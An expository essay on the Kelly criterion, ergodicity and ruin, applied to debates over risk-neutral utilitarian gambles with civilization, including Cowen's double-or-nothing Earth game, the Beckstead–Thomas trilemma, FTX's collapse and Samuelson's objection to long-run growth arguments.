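# Kelly betting, ruin avoidance and ergodicity as models for gambles with civilization

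## Averages, compounding and ruin: the mathematics of repeated bets

Advanced AI might make the world far richer but might also end civilization, so building it can look like a bet that stakes everything. Writers on AI have borrowed gamblers' theory of bets that pay well on average but can ruin whoever takes them.

The best-known piece of that theory is the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. It came from communications engineering. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears results before the bookmakers do, over a private wire that sometimes garbles them, and calculated how fast the gambler's money could grow. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who created the theory of card counting at blackjack, learned of the paper in 1960 and applied the rule in casinos and later in the stock market. In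 *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) reports that it helped him make bets totalling 80 billion dollars over thirty years.

The question of how to judge a gamble is much older than the Kelly rule. The London Mathematical Laboratory's website *Ergodicity Economics* traces it to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who in the seventeenth century valued gambles by what they pay on average, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 proposed averaging something other than money. The physicist Ole Peters has argued for nearly twenty years that economists seldom check whether an average over many players describes what happens to one player over time, a check that physicists make routinely.

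### One coin, two averages

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It is what a very large crowd would average if each member took the gamble once.

In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters considers a player who stakes all their wealth on each flip of a fair coin. Heads increases that wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. If the player starts with $100, one flip leaves them with $150 or $60 with equal probability, so the expected value is $105, a gain of 5%. After two flips, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, another 5% gain, but three of the four results are losses.

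The two players in the middle each flip one head and one tail. A head and then a tail turns $100 into $150 and then $90, and a tail and then a head also ends at $90. Each such pair costs the player 10%, or about 5% a flip. Over a long run, heads and tails turn up in nearly equal proportions, so the typical player's money shrinks by about 5% a round while the mean grows by 5% a round.

After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the starting wealth. The median player has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails and has 0.9^50 of the starting wealth, or about 52 cents of the original $100. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and about 1% have reached the mean. Roughly two-thirds of the mean comes from the approximately one player in 25,000 who threw 70 or more heads.

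The *ensemble average* is the expected value, the average across all the ways the game could go. The *time average* is what a single player experiences over a long run of plays. A quantity is *ergodic* when these two averages are equal. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the idea in the 1870s for physical systems, according to the Santa Fe Institute's notice of a 2025 textbook by Peters and Alexander Adamou. The growth of wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because the ensemble average is a gain of 5% a round and the time average is a loss of about 5%.

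Both figures are correct, and they come from taking two limits in different orders. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (Peters, 2009) treats the growth rate as an estimate that depends on the number of players and the length of play. The estimate converges to the ensemble figure as the number of players grows with the length of play fixed, and to the time figure as the length of play grows with a single player. A finite group playing for a finite time falls between these limits. For example, a simulation of 1,000 players over 100 rounds will usually give an average well below 131 times the starting wealth, because it will seldom include even one player with 70 heads.

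The averages diverge because winnings and losses compound; randomness alone isn't enough. Suppose the same coin pays 50 cents on heads and costs 40 cents on tails, whatever the player's wealth, and the player has enough savings to cover a bad run. The expected gain is 5 cents a round, and a player who keeps going will average about that. After 100 rounds, about 86% of players are ahead, compared with 14% when winnings and losses compound.

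Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and who may not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize expected value every week, because his fortune is the sum of separate results. If he could reinvest, each result would multiply his fortune instead. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue more generally that evaluating a gamble requires knowing how it repeats. If gains and losses add, the change in wealth per round is ergodic, and its expected value is a sound guide to the long run. If they multiply, the ergodic quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann add that their methods give little insight into a gamble that isn't part of a sequence.

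### How much to stake

The coin game exposes all the player's money on every flip. Most real bettors can hold some back, so they have to decide how much.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, where p is greater than one half, and bets on heads pay even money, so a winning $1 bet makes a $1 profit. The bettor's *bankroll* is all the money they have for betting, including past winnings. To maximize expected value, the bettor should stake the whole bankroll every time, because each extra dollar staked adds the same positive amount to the expected profit. Kelly saw that this strategy eventually ruins anyone who keeps following it, because a single loss takes the whole bankroll and a loss is certain in an unlimited run of bets.

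Suppose instead that the bettor stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll every round. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n rounds with W wins and L losses, the starting bankroll has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Take the natural logarithm and divide by the number of rounds, and the average growth per round comes out as (W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f). As the rounds pile up, the law of large numbers drives the share of wins toward p and the share of losses toward 1 − p. In the long run, then, the bettor's growth per round approaches

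g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is the *growth rate*: the expected logarithm of the factor by which one round multiplies the bankroll. To find the stake that makes it largest, set its slope to zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

Multiplying out gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), and the terms in pf cancel, which leaves

f* = 2p − 1.

The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. The result is the *Kelly fraction*, the share of the bankroll that maximizes the growth rate when staked every round. For an even-money bet, it equals the bettor's edge, the expected profit per dollar staked. The bettor therefore stakes nothing on a fair coin, and the whole bankroll only on a coin that never loses.

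With p = 0.6 the Kelly fraction is 20%. Other stakes fare as follows, starting from $25 and playing 300 rounds:

| Stake each round | Growth of the mean per round | Growth of one player per round, over time | Median bankroll after 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about 1.5% | about $2,280 |
| 20% | 4% | about 2.0% | about $10,500 |
| 40% | 8% | about −0.2% | about $12 |
| 100% | 20% | total loss | $0 |

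The mean column rises in a straight line with the stake, so it gives no reason to avoid the bottom row. The player's own growth rises with the stake at first, peaks and then collapses. Halving the Kelly stake reduces growth by only about a quarter, while doubling it makes growth slightly negative.

One win and one loss at stake f, in either order, multiply the bankroll by (1 + f)(1 − f), which is 1 − f². Betting 20% therefore costs 4% on every such pair, and betting 40% costs 16%. The growth rate g(f) rises and then falls because the benefit of a larger stake grows in proportion to f, while the damage grows with its square. For modest stakes, g(f) is close to (2p − 1)f − f²/2, which peaks at the Kelly fraction and returns to zero at twice that fraction. Without the approximation, the break-even stake for the 60% coin is about 39%.

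Thorp sets out the theorem that a bettor who keeps staking less than the break-even fraction of the bankroll will, with probability one, eventually pass any target and stay above it. If the bettor keeps staking more than that fraction, the bankroll tends to zero, also with probability one, even though every bet is favourable. In Thorp's example, the coin wins 53% of the time, the Kelly stake is 6% of the bankroll, and the break-even stake is about 12%.

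A bettor who stakes 100% every round loses everything at the first loss. The chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6^10, about 0.6%, and a bettor who does so holds 1,024 times the starting bankroll. The expected value is therefore a little over six times the starting bankroll, although every bettor ends with either 1,024 times that amount or nothing.

For other odds, suppose a winning dollar earns b dollars of profit and a losing dollar disappears. The same derivation gives

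f* = p − (1 − p)/b,

the form in which Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, state it. An equivalent recipe is to divide the edge by the odds. Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, applies it to a loaded die that shows a six with probability 0.2 and pays five to one. The edge is 20 cents on the dollar, just as with the 60% coin, but the bettor loses four times in five, and the Kelly stake is only 4%. Two bets with the same expected profit can call for very different stakes.

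Thorp also gives a version for bets that lose only part of the stake. For the +50%/−40% coin flip from the start of this section, the best share of wealth to expose is 25%, with the rest kept out of the game. The player's wealth then grows by about 0.6% a round. At 50%, it doesn't grow. Lynn calculates that a player who exposes the best share ends up around 500 times richer after 1,000 flips. In the original game, players must expose everything, which is four times the Kelly fraction.

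People who play such a game without knowing the formula tend to play it badly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms. The players had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they were told would land heads 60% of the time, and the payout was capped at $250. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of the bankroll reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip at some point. The average bet was 15% of the bankroll, within the range that did well in the simulations, but individual players swung between betting far too little and far too much, and under the growth formula the large bets lower growth much more than the small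 bets raise it.

### Utility, and why the logarithm appears twice

Economists usually measure outcomes in *utility*, rather than the money or growth used so far. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person who gets it, and economists assume that a rational bettor maximizes its expected value. If each extra dollar adds the same utility, the bettor is *risk neutral* and cares only about the expected amount of money, however widely the outcomes vary. For most people, though, an extra thousand dollars matters more when they have little than when they have a lot. A *curved* (or concave) value function describes this pattern, in which value keeps rising with the amount of a good, but by less for each additional unit.

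*Log utility*, the best-known curved utility function, sets utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much utility as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a bettor who takes log utility literally refuses any chance of losing everything, however small.

Economists often place log utility within a family of functions that differ in one number, γ (gamma), which sets how sharply the curve bends:

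u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), with u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

At γ = 0 the function is a straight line, and each doubling of wealth is worth twice as much as the one before. At γ = 1 every doubling is worth the same. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − 1/x, and each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. These gains add up to a finite total, so utility stays below 1 however rich the bettor becomes. Utility has a ceiling for every γ above 1.

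The link with Kelly takes one line. A bettor who stakes the fraction f for n rounds has an expected log wealth of

E[ln Xₙ] = ln X₀ + n g(f),

where X₀ is the starting bankroll and Xₙ the bankroll after n rounds. The starting bankroll and the number of rounds are fixed, so the only way to raise expected log wealth is to raise g(f). Whoever maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth therefore picks the same stake as whoever maximizes the growth rate. This is true even when n = 1. A bettor with log utility stakes 20% on the 60% coin in a game of a single flip, where there is no long run to speak of.

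Bernoulli and Kelly arrived at the same formula for different reasons. Bernoulli used the logarithm because he thought it described what money is worth to people. Kelly said his rule had nothing to do with the value of money and used the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". Peters agrees with Kelly and treats the apparent log utility as a by-product of averaging over time. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson objected to pressing the rule on every investor, since no single strategy can maximize every utility function.

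The choice of γ makes a large difference to the stake. For an even-money bet, a bettor with curvature γ does best at the f that satisfies

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ).

On the 60% coin this gives 20% for γ = 1, the Kelly stake. A more cautious bettor with γ = 2 stakes about 10%. One with γ = 0.5 stakes about 38%, almost at the break-even point, and accepts hardly any long-run growth in exchange for a larger chance of a very large win. As γ approaches zero, the stake approaches the whole bankroll. The stakes differ because the bettors have different attitudes to risk, not because any of them has made an arithmetical mistake.

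The answer also depends on what the bettor counts as the bankroll. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, an online essay, describes an even-money game with a three-quarters chance of winning, where the log-utility stake is half of everything the player owns. Most people find that reckless. But a young professional's wealth also includes decades of future wages. If those wages are worth 20% of present savings, half of the total is 60% of the savings. If they are worth at least as much as the savings, the log-utility bettor should stake all of the savings. A bettor who then loses still has the future wages, so their total wealth hasn't reached zero.

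### Ruin

*Ruin* is a loss from which no recovery is possible. In probability theory it is an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave. The player with 52 cents left after 100 flips can still recover with enough heads, but a player with nothing cannot, because each head only multiplies the money the player already has.

A bettor who stakes a fixed fraction below 100% never reaches exactly zero if money is infinitely divisible. Real money can't be divided below a cent and casinos set minimum bets, so ruin in the strict sense is always possible, though Thorp considers the chance negligible when the minimum bet is small compared with the starting bankroll. Thorp also uses "ruin" more loosely, for a bankroll that is certain to fall below any given positive amount. In that sense, the bettor who stakes 40% on the 60% coin is also heading for ruin. The strict sense is the relevant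 one when a single bad outcome ends the game.

For that case the arithmetic is short. Let p now stand for the chance of ruin in one round, and suppose that it stays the same from round to round and that the rounds are independent. The chance of surviving one round is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n rounds is

(1 − p)^n.

With a 1% risk per round, the probability of surviving 10 rounds is about 90%. It falls to one half by round 69 and to about 37% by round 100. For any constant risk p above zero, the probability keeps falling toward zero, and a smaller p only slows the fall. If the risk differs from round to round, the probability of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances of surviving each round.

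Expected value can keep growing even as ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose each round adds 5% to a player's bankroll with probability 99% and wipes it out with probability 1%. The mean bankroll grows by almost 4% a round. After 100 rounds, the survivors have about 131 times their starting bankroll and the mean over all players is about 48 times the starting amount, but the median player has nothing. After 500 rounds, the mean is more than 250 million times the starting amount, and fewer than 7 players in 1,000 have any money left.

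## The case for taking every favourable gamble

Most people would be foolish to stake all their savings on every favourable bet, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. The value of additional lives may not diminish in this way. Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being that results, and a second billion happy people add as much to that total as the first billion. Some utilitarians conclude that a gamble with humanity's future is worth taking whenever its expected value is higher than the value of what humanity already has.

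### Two Earths or none

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put this view to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and meant to give most of his fortune away. In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asks whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, should be risk neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried says he feels very strongly that the answer is yes. Cowen then proposes a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asks whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

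Bankman-Fried's one condition was that the two Earths be in universes that don't interact. If they shared a universe, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, so creating it might not double anything. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but he agreed to set that aside. Cowen objected that someone who kept playing would end up with nothing. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," Bankman-Fried replied. He never gave a plain yes, though Cowen later reported his answer as one, and he set no limit on the number of rounds. He was troubled, though, by the possibility of infinite payoffs. He said that they stop expected values from behaving sensibly, and that nobody he knew of had thought about this and come away satisfied.

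The puzzle is decades older than the interview. *The train to crazy town*, an online essay about how far to follow utilitarian reasoning, quotes a version with the same odds by the writer Sam Atis, who calls it "Thomas Hurka's St Petersburg Paradox", after the philosopher. Hurka's name has been attached to the gamble since at least 1989, when the economist Yew-Kwang Ng put "Hurka's Gamble" in the title of a reply to Cowen's *Normative population theory* (1989). Cowen cites that reply in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996), so he had known of the gamble for at least 25 years when he offered it to Bankman-Fried.

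### From equal lives to staking everything

The risk-neutral position combines two claims. The first is that every life counts the same however many others there are. This makes value linear in lives, so a thousand equally good lives are worth a thousand times as much as one. The second is that a gamble is worth its expected value. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, describes the combination as a common approach, on which the best prospect has the highest probability-weighted sum of total moral value. The first claim doesn't imply risk neutrality without the second. A person could think two Earths exactly twice as good as one and still prefer one for certain to a 51% chance of two.

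Six months later, Cowen interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill defended the claim about gambles. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), he says that an even chance of saving ten people is better than saving one for certain, because over time such choices save more lives. He argues that anyone who thinks this reasoning fails at a large enough scale has to say where, and he sees no qualitative change at a thousand lives, a million or a billion.

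The argument that favourable gambles work out over time assumes that someone survives each loss to make the next choice. A rescuer who fails to save ten people today can save ten others tomorrow, and the results average out. If a gamble loses the Earth, nobody is left to gamble again, so the results can't average out unless parallel worlds somehow supply the missing repetitions. Without them, the case for taking every favourable gamble needs a justification that doesn't rely on long-run averages.

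Once both claims are in place, the rest is arithmetic. It runs by *backward induction*, which means solving the last round first and working back to the start. Suppose the bettor enters the last round with a bankroll of x and stakes s of it on the 51% bet. The expected result is

x + 0.51s − 0.49s = x + 0.02s.

This is largest when s = x, so the bettor stakes everything, and a bankroll of x going into the last round is worth 1.02x. In the round before, each unit carried forward is worth 1.02 units, so every unit staked still adds the same positive amount and the bettor again stakes everything. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a bankroll of x with n rounds to go is worth 1.02ⁿx. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, quotes a shorter derivation by Abram Demski. When rounds are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected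 values, so maximizing each round separately maximizes the whole.

Every round of Cowen's game stakes everything, but the conclusion is the same. The chance that anything is left after ten rounds at 51% is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840, and a bettor who wins all ten has 1,024 Earths. The expected value is 1,024 × 0.51^10, or about 1.22 Earths, so a risk-neutral bettor prefers playing to keeping one Earth.

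| Double or nothing | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 1 round | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 51%, 10 rounds | about 0.12% | 1,024 | about 1.22 |
| 90%, 10 rounds | about 35% | 1,024 | about 357 |
| 90%, 200 rounds | about 1 in 1.4 billion | about 1.6 × 10^60 | about 1.1 × 10^51 |

The 90% rows come from Cowen's conversation with MacAskill. MacAskill first responded to the 51% gamble by saying that his intuitive returns to value diminish very fast. He would take one galaxy full of bliss over an even chance of all 20 billion reachable galaxies. He also wanted much better odds than 51% because he gives weight to several moral theories. Cowen then offered 90/10 odds over 200 rounds, and MacAskill accepted that this restored the difficulty. At 90% per round, the chance that anything is left falls below one half by the seventh round.

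Accepting the same odds can look quite reasonable in another setting. In *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, an online essay, all 1,024 residents of a town have a fatal parasite, and each gold coin buys a cure for one resident chosen at random. The town has one coin, and the pharmacist offers to play double or nothing for it, with a 51% chance of winning each round, for as many rounds as the coin's owner likes. Spending the coin at once gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of living. Playing until there are either enough coins to cure everyone or none left raises that chance to about 1 in 840. It would be odd for any resident to object to playing, even though the whole town would then almost certainly die.

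Everyone in the town dies without treatment, so the gamble raises each resident's chance of living. In Cowen's game, by contrast, each living person gives up a secure existence for a 0.12% chance of keeping it, and nearly all the gains go to people who would otherwise never exist. To justify this game, counting lives equally has to include giving those possible people the same weight as the people who would die. Many who accept the town's gamble will reject that step. The essay rejects it too, on the grounds that creating a life does not fully make up for destroying one.

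In the town, the case for staking everything also depends heavily on having few rounds. A reader of the essay worked out that staking one coin at a time, with no limit on rounds, would give about a 4% chance of saving everyone, more than thirty times the chance from staking everything. Because there are only 1,024 people to cure, a bettor with enough time loses nothing by betting slowly. Staking everything makes sense when the rounds will run out before the bettor reaches the limit on possible gains.

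### Never stopping

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep on playing, which suggests a game without one.

In such a game, a player who never stops loses everything with probability one. Yet playing one more round and then stopping always has an expected value 2% higher than stopping now. A plan to stop after eleven wins therefore beats a plan to stop after ten, a plan to stop after twelve beats both, and there is no best plan. Never stopping is the limit of this series of improvements, but it is the worst plan of all because the player never collects the prizes that make the expected value grow.

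The theorem still holds for ten rounds or a million, but "always take the favourable bet" fails as a policy for a game with no end. A risk-neutral player could promise to stop after ten wins, but after the tenth they would have the same reason to play another round as they had to play the last one. Unless something outside the theory holds them to the promise, they will play until they lose. This seems to be a real defect in the position, whether or not the gamble feels monstrous.

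It also doesn't depend on poor odds or on killing anyone. In *St. Petersburg Demon*, another online essay, a demon is about to create a universe of ten happy people. He offers to double the number each time a traveller throws three dice, but he will create nothing if they all show six. The chance of that is only 1 in 216 per throw, so each throw nearly doubles the expected number of people, but after 150 throws the demon is more likely than not to create nothing.

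The name "St. Petersburg" fits these games only loosely. In the original game, a player pays once to enter, and the prize doubles with each consecutive head. Each possible run length adds the same amount to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play. Cowen's player chooses each round whether to gamble again, and the expected value is finite for any number of rounds fixed in advance.

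### Whether a second Earth doubles anything

At 51% odds, a single round is worth playing only if two Earths are worth more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as much as one, so the second Earth must be worth at least 96% as much as the first. A very slight discount on the value of additional people is therefore enough to reject the bet. Hurka (1983) defended a discount of this kind in *Value and population size*, which sets out principles on which extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. This reply is harder to make at better odds. At 90%, the second Earth needs to be worth only about 11% as much as the first, so rejecting the bet takes a much steeper discount. On such principles, the acceptable extinction risk depends on how quickly the value of additional people declines as the population grows.

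Limits on matter and energy give another reason to doubt the gamble, which doesn't depend on discounting anybody's life. MacAskill pointed out to Cowen that nearly all value lies in the future, so doubling the present world wouldn't double what is at stake. Suppose civilization would eventually spread to everything it can reach. A second Earth in the same universe would then bring that future forward a little and add few lives to it, while losing the gamble would forfeit all of it. A risk-neutral utilitarian who expects this should turn the gamble down, because it isn't favourable. Bankman-Fried's condition about separate universes removes this objection.

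Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, observes that the universe seems to contain a finite amount of matter and energy, which limits how many people there could ever be. This limit solves the problem of never stopping, since the doublings have to end, but it doesn't make the linear bettor cautious. Suppose civilization would otherwise fill one galaxy, and take MacAskill's figure of 20 billion galaxies within reach, which leaves room for 34 doublings. Someone who plays all 34 rounds, with a 51% chance of winning each, has about 1 chance in 9 billion of keeping anything. The expected value is about 1.96 galaxies, so a risk-neutral bettor would accept almost certain extinction for an expected gain of less than one galaxy.

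A participant in an online discussion, *Would you destroy a better world to save this one?*, restates the gamble without resources. A "Cosmic Flipper" offers a coin flip: heads slightly more than doubles whatever value a person places on the universe, including its future, and tails destroys it. The participant admits that nothing like this could literally happen. Because the doubling of value is stipulated, the remaining dispute is whether a gamble is worth its expected value. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the same objection to the St. Petersburg game, that it is impossible, and isn't persuaded.

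### The price of refusing

*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* then makes the Earth game harder to refuse. It replaces the 51% chance of two Earths with an even chance of a million, which outweighs any modest discount on extra lives. It next considers the objection that no one person may impose such a risk on everyone else, and responds by adding a worldwide vote in which 60% choose to play. The reader is now an official who can veto the result. The essay raises no further objections and gives no answer. One commenter concludes that taking the bet is fine under those conditions, and that people are reluctant because they fail to grasp how much a million Earths is.

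The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas turn this discomfort into a general argument in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They start with a good future that is certain, then consider a long series of offers. Each offer multiplies the current chance of getting anything by 0.99 and makes the prize better by as large a factor as anyone likes. Each swap looks attractive on its own, but after 1,000 swaps the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million.

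Someone who accepts every swap seems bound to prefer the last gamble to the certain good future. Beckstead and Thomas call such a rule *reckless*, because following it means giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous. Someone who refuses any of the swaps follows a *timid* rule, which means passing up an improvement, however large, to avoid a slightly smaller chance of winning. The only other option is to accept each swap but deny that the last gamble is better than the certain good future, which means giving up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Every rule for valuing gambles has at least one of these three defects.

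Each one has drawbacks. Reckless rules have trouble with the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's wager, in which any chance at all of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs every finite good. MacAskill says he declines to follow the wager in practice. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness in general leads to these problems, whether or not a person accepts expected utility theory.

People aren't usually this timid, though timidity can look like ordinary prudence. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis gives the example of refusing to walk to the shops because a car might hit you. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on total value. Cowen found that this has the awkward consequence that everyone on Earth would be worth almost nothing if astronomers discovered enough people on other planets. In an earlier thesis that also discusses the paradox, Beckstead (2013) argued that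 views on which extra lives have diminishing value also face extreme difficulties.

The trilemma is the best defence of risk neutrality, because it removes the critic's assumption that some sensible rule could replace risk neutrality. But it doesn't justify playing Cowen's game. Each swap in the chain barely changes the chance of winning, whereas Cowen's player lowers it by 49 percentage points just to double the prize. Suppose someone values n Earths at the square root of n. They refuse Cowen's game, because a 51% chance of two Earths is worth only about 0.72 of one to them. They still take every swap in the chain if the prize is big enough, so their rule is reckless, like risk neutrality, rather than timid or intransitive. The trilemma shows that every rule has an ugly consequence, but not which rule has the least bad one.

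Cowen himself answers that utilitarian reasoning works for middle-sized questions such as rent control and tariffs but shouldn't be applied to the whole world. He told MacAskill that the demand to rank every possible outcome doesn't really work anywhere. In 1996, however, he had called limiting utilitarianism's scope "a surrender, not a solution." MacAskill's complaint about the missing boundary applies to this limit too. A later essay, *Puzzles for everyone*, argues that these problems face every moral view, not only utilitarianism. Another, *Puzzles for Some*, replies that Beckstead and Thomas's setup already assumes a chooser whose ends fit on a numerical scale and who assigns a probability to every state of the world.

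### FTX

Ten months after the interview, FTX collapsed. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that Bankman-Fried overextended himself on cryptocurrency bets at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and covered the losses with FTX customers' deposits. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) records that Judge Kaplan described him at the sentencing as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth.

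Bankman-Fried had applied risk neutrality to money too. He argued that the world's problems could absorb at least $100 billion before a donor ran short of good things to fund, so a donor should value the second billion as much as the first. In 2020 he considered a one-off bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake on a $100,000 bankroll is about $10,000, but he said he would probably bet $50,000.

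Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried had his facts about charity wrong. Twice the money may buy twice as many mosquito nets, but FTX's charitable fund mostly supported small new organisations, where the first grant does more good than the tenth. If so, even a donor who is perfectly risk neutral about lives should be cautious with money, because lives saved don't rise in proportion to dollars given. Bankman-Fried's favourite example of a bold bet was founding FTX with a 20% chance of success. Constantin notes that an ordinary cautious entrepreneur would take that bet too, so it isn't evidence for or against risk neutrality.

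It is harder to say whether the philosophy caused the crash. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives an 80% chance that the attitude to risk was a necessary cause, and counts the fraudulent loans to Alameda as another. A reader commenting on it blames arrogance and negligence instead, and suspects that the talk of expected value may have been a smokescreen. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Bankman-Fried several times, told Confino that he was terrible at assessing risk. That criticism concerns the probabilities Bankman-Fried used, and even a good decision rule leads to bad bets when the probabilities are wrong.

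FTX's bankruptcy is consistent with the theorem about linear bettors. The theorem's defenders have never denied that a player who keeps staking everything will nearly always go broke. But the bankruptcy does count against the assumption that a real gambler is in the situation the theorem describes, with known odds, a stake that belongs to the gambler and losses that end at zero. FTX's losses fell on depositors who hadn't agreed to play. The fraud doesn't depend on any attitude to risk, since a cautious Kelly bettor who secretly staked customers' deposits would have committed it too.

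## The case for maximizing long-run growth, and the economists' reply

A risk-neutral bettor accepts almost certain ruin for the sake of the few outcomes in which the bets keep winning. Supporters of growth-rate maximization reject that trade because a gambler, like a civilization, lives through only one sequence of wins and losses. They judge a gamble by its effect on that sequence over time.

The case for maximizing long-run growth rests on a theorem that hardly anyone disputes. For more than sixty years, people have argued over whether the theorem gives anyone a reason to bet one way rather than another.

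### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Suppose two gamblers play the same favourable game for ever, one always staking the Kelly fraction of their bankroll and the other always staking a different fraction. Kelly showed that, with probability one, the first eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

The proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Divide the first gambler's bankroll by the second's and take the logarithm of the ratio. If both bet on the same flips, each flip adds a random amount to this logarithm, and the expected amount is

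g(f*) − g(f),

where f* is the Kelly fraction and f is the rival's. The difference is positive because the growth rate g peaks at f*. Over many rounds the average amount added settles close to this positive number, so the logarithm climbs past any level and eventually stays above it.

This can take a while. Suppose the rival stakes 10% on the 60% coin, half the Kelly fraction. The Kelly gambler leads whenever more than about 57.5% of the flips so far are heads. The chance of that is about 70% after 100 flips and 94% after 1,000. After 10,000 flips, the rival has roughly one chance in five million of leading.

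Kelly's proof covers only rivals who always bet the same fraction of their wealth. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying that fraction, for instance after a losing streak. In 1961, Breiman asked which betting system reaches a distant target soonest, and which produces the largest fortune after a fixed number of plays. In the long run, the answer to both is the system that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and this system is essentially unique.

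The word "essentially" limits the result to strategies whose expected log wealth falls further and further below the Kelly bettor's. Against any such strategy, the probability that the Kelly bettor is ahead tends to one as the rounds go on. The result doesn't cover a gambler who bets oddly for a week and then follows Kelly for ever, because that gambler doesn't keep falling further behind.

That statement covers only who leads, not how badly the Kelly bettor does in the shrinking share of cases where the rival leads. The economist Paul Samuelson based his objection on those cases.

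### Samuelson's objection

The debate started with a bet that Samuelson offered some colleagues over lunch, which he describes in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). They would win $200 or lose $100 on one coin toss. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take the bet if Samuelson would let him make it 100 times. He would then come out ahead if he called at least 34 of the 100 tosses correctly, and the chance of that is above 99%.

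Samuelson replied with a proof that the colleague was contradicting himself. Suppose the colleague has played 99 of the tosses. The last one is then a single bet of the kind he refuses, so he would rather stop there. But then the 99th toss is the last one, and he would rather stop at 98. The same reasoning applies to every earlier toss, so he should never begin.

The proof assumes that he would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who refuses a single toss now, but would accept it if a little richer, can consistently accept a long series. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that later economists constructed such cases.

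A long series of bets makes a loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss, in this case to $10,000. Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurer who covers twice as many ships can lose twice as much. If twice as many people also share ownership of the insurer, each owner's largest possible loss stays the same and a loss becomes less likely. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2.

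He could have defended himself by giving up expected utility and choosing whatever is more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson had two objections to that rule. First, it would require him to accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. Cowen's two-Earths game has the same odds, so the rule would also require him to accept a single round of it. Second, the rule can produce circular choices. Suppose bet X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while bet Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. He would choose X over not betting, and not betting over Z, because each choice has a 51% chance of leaving him better off. But he would also choose Z over X, because Z beats X about 74% of the time.

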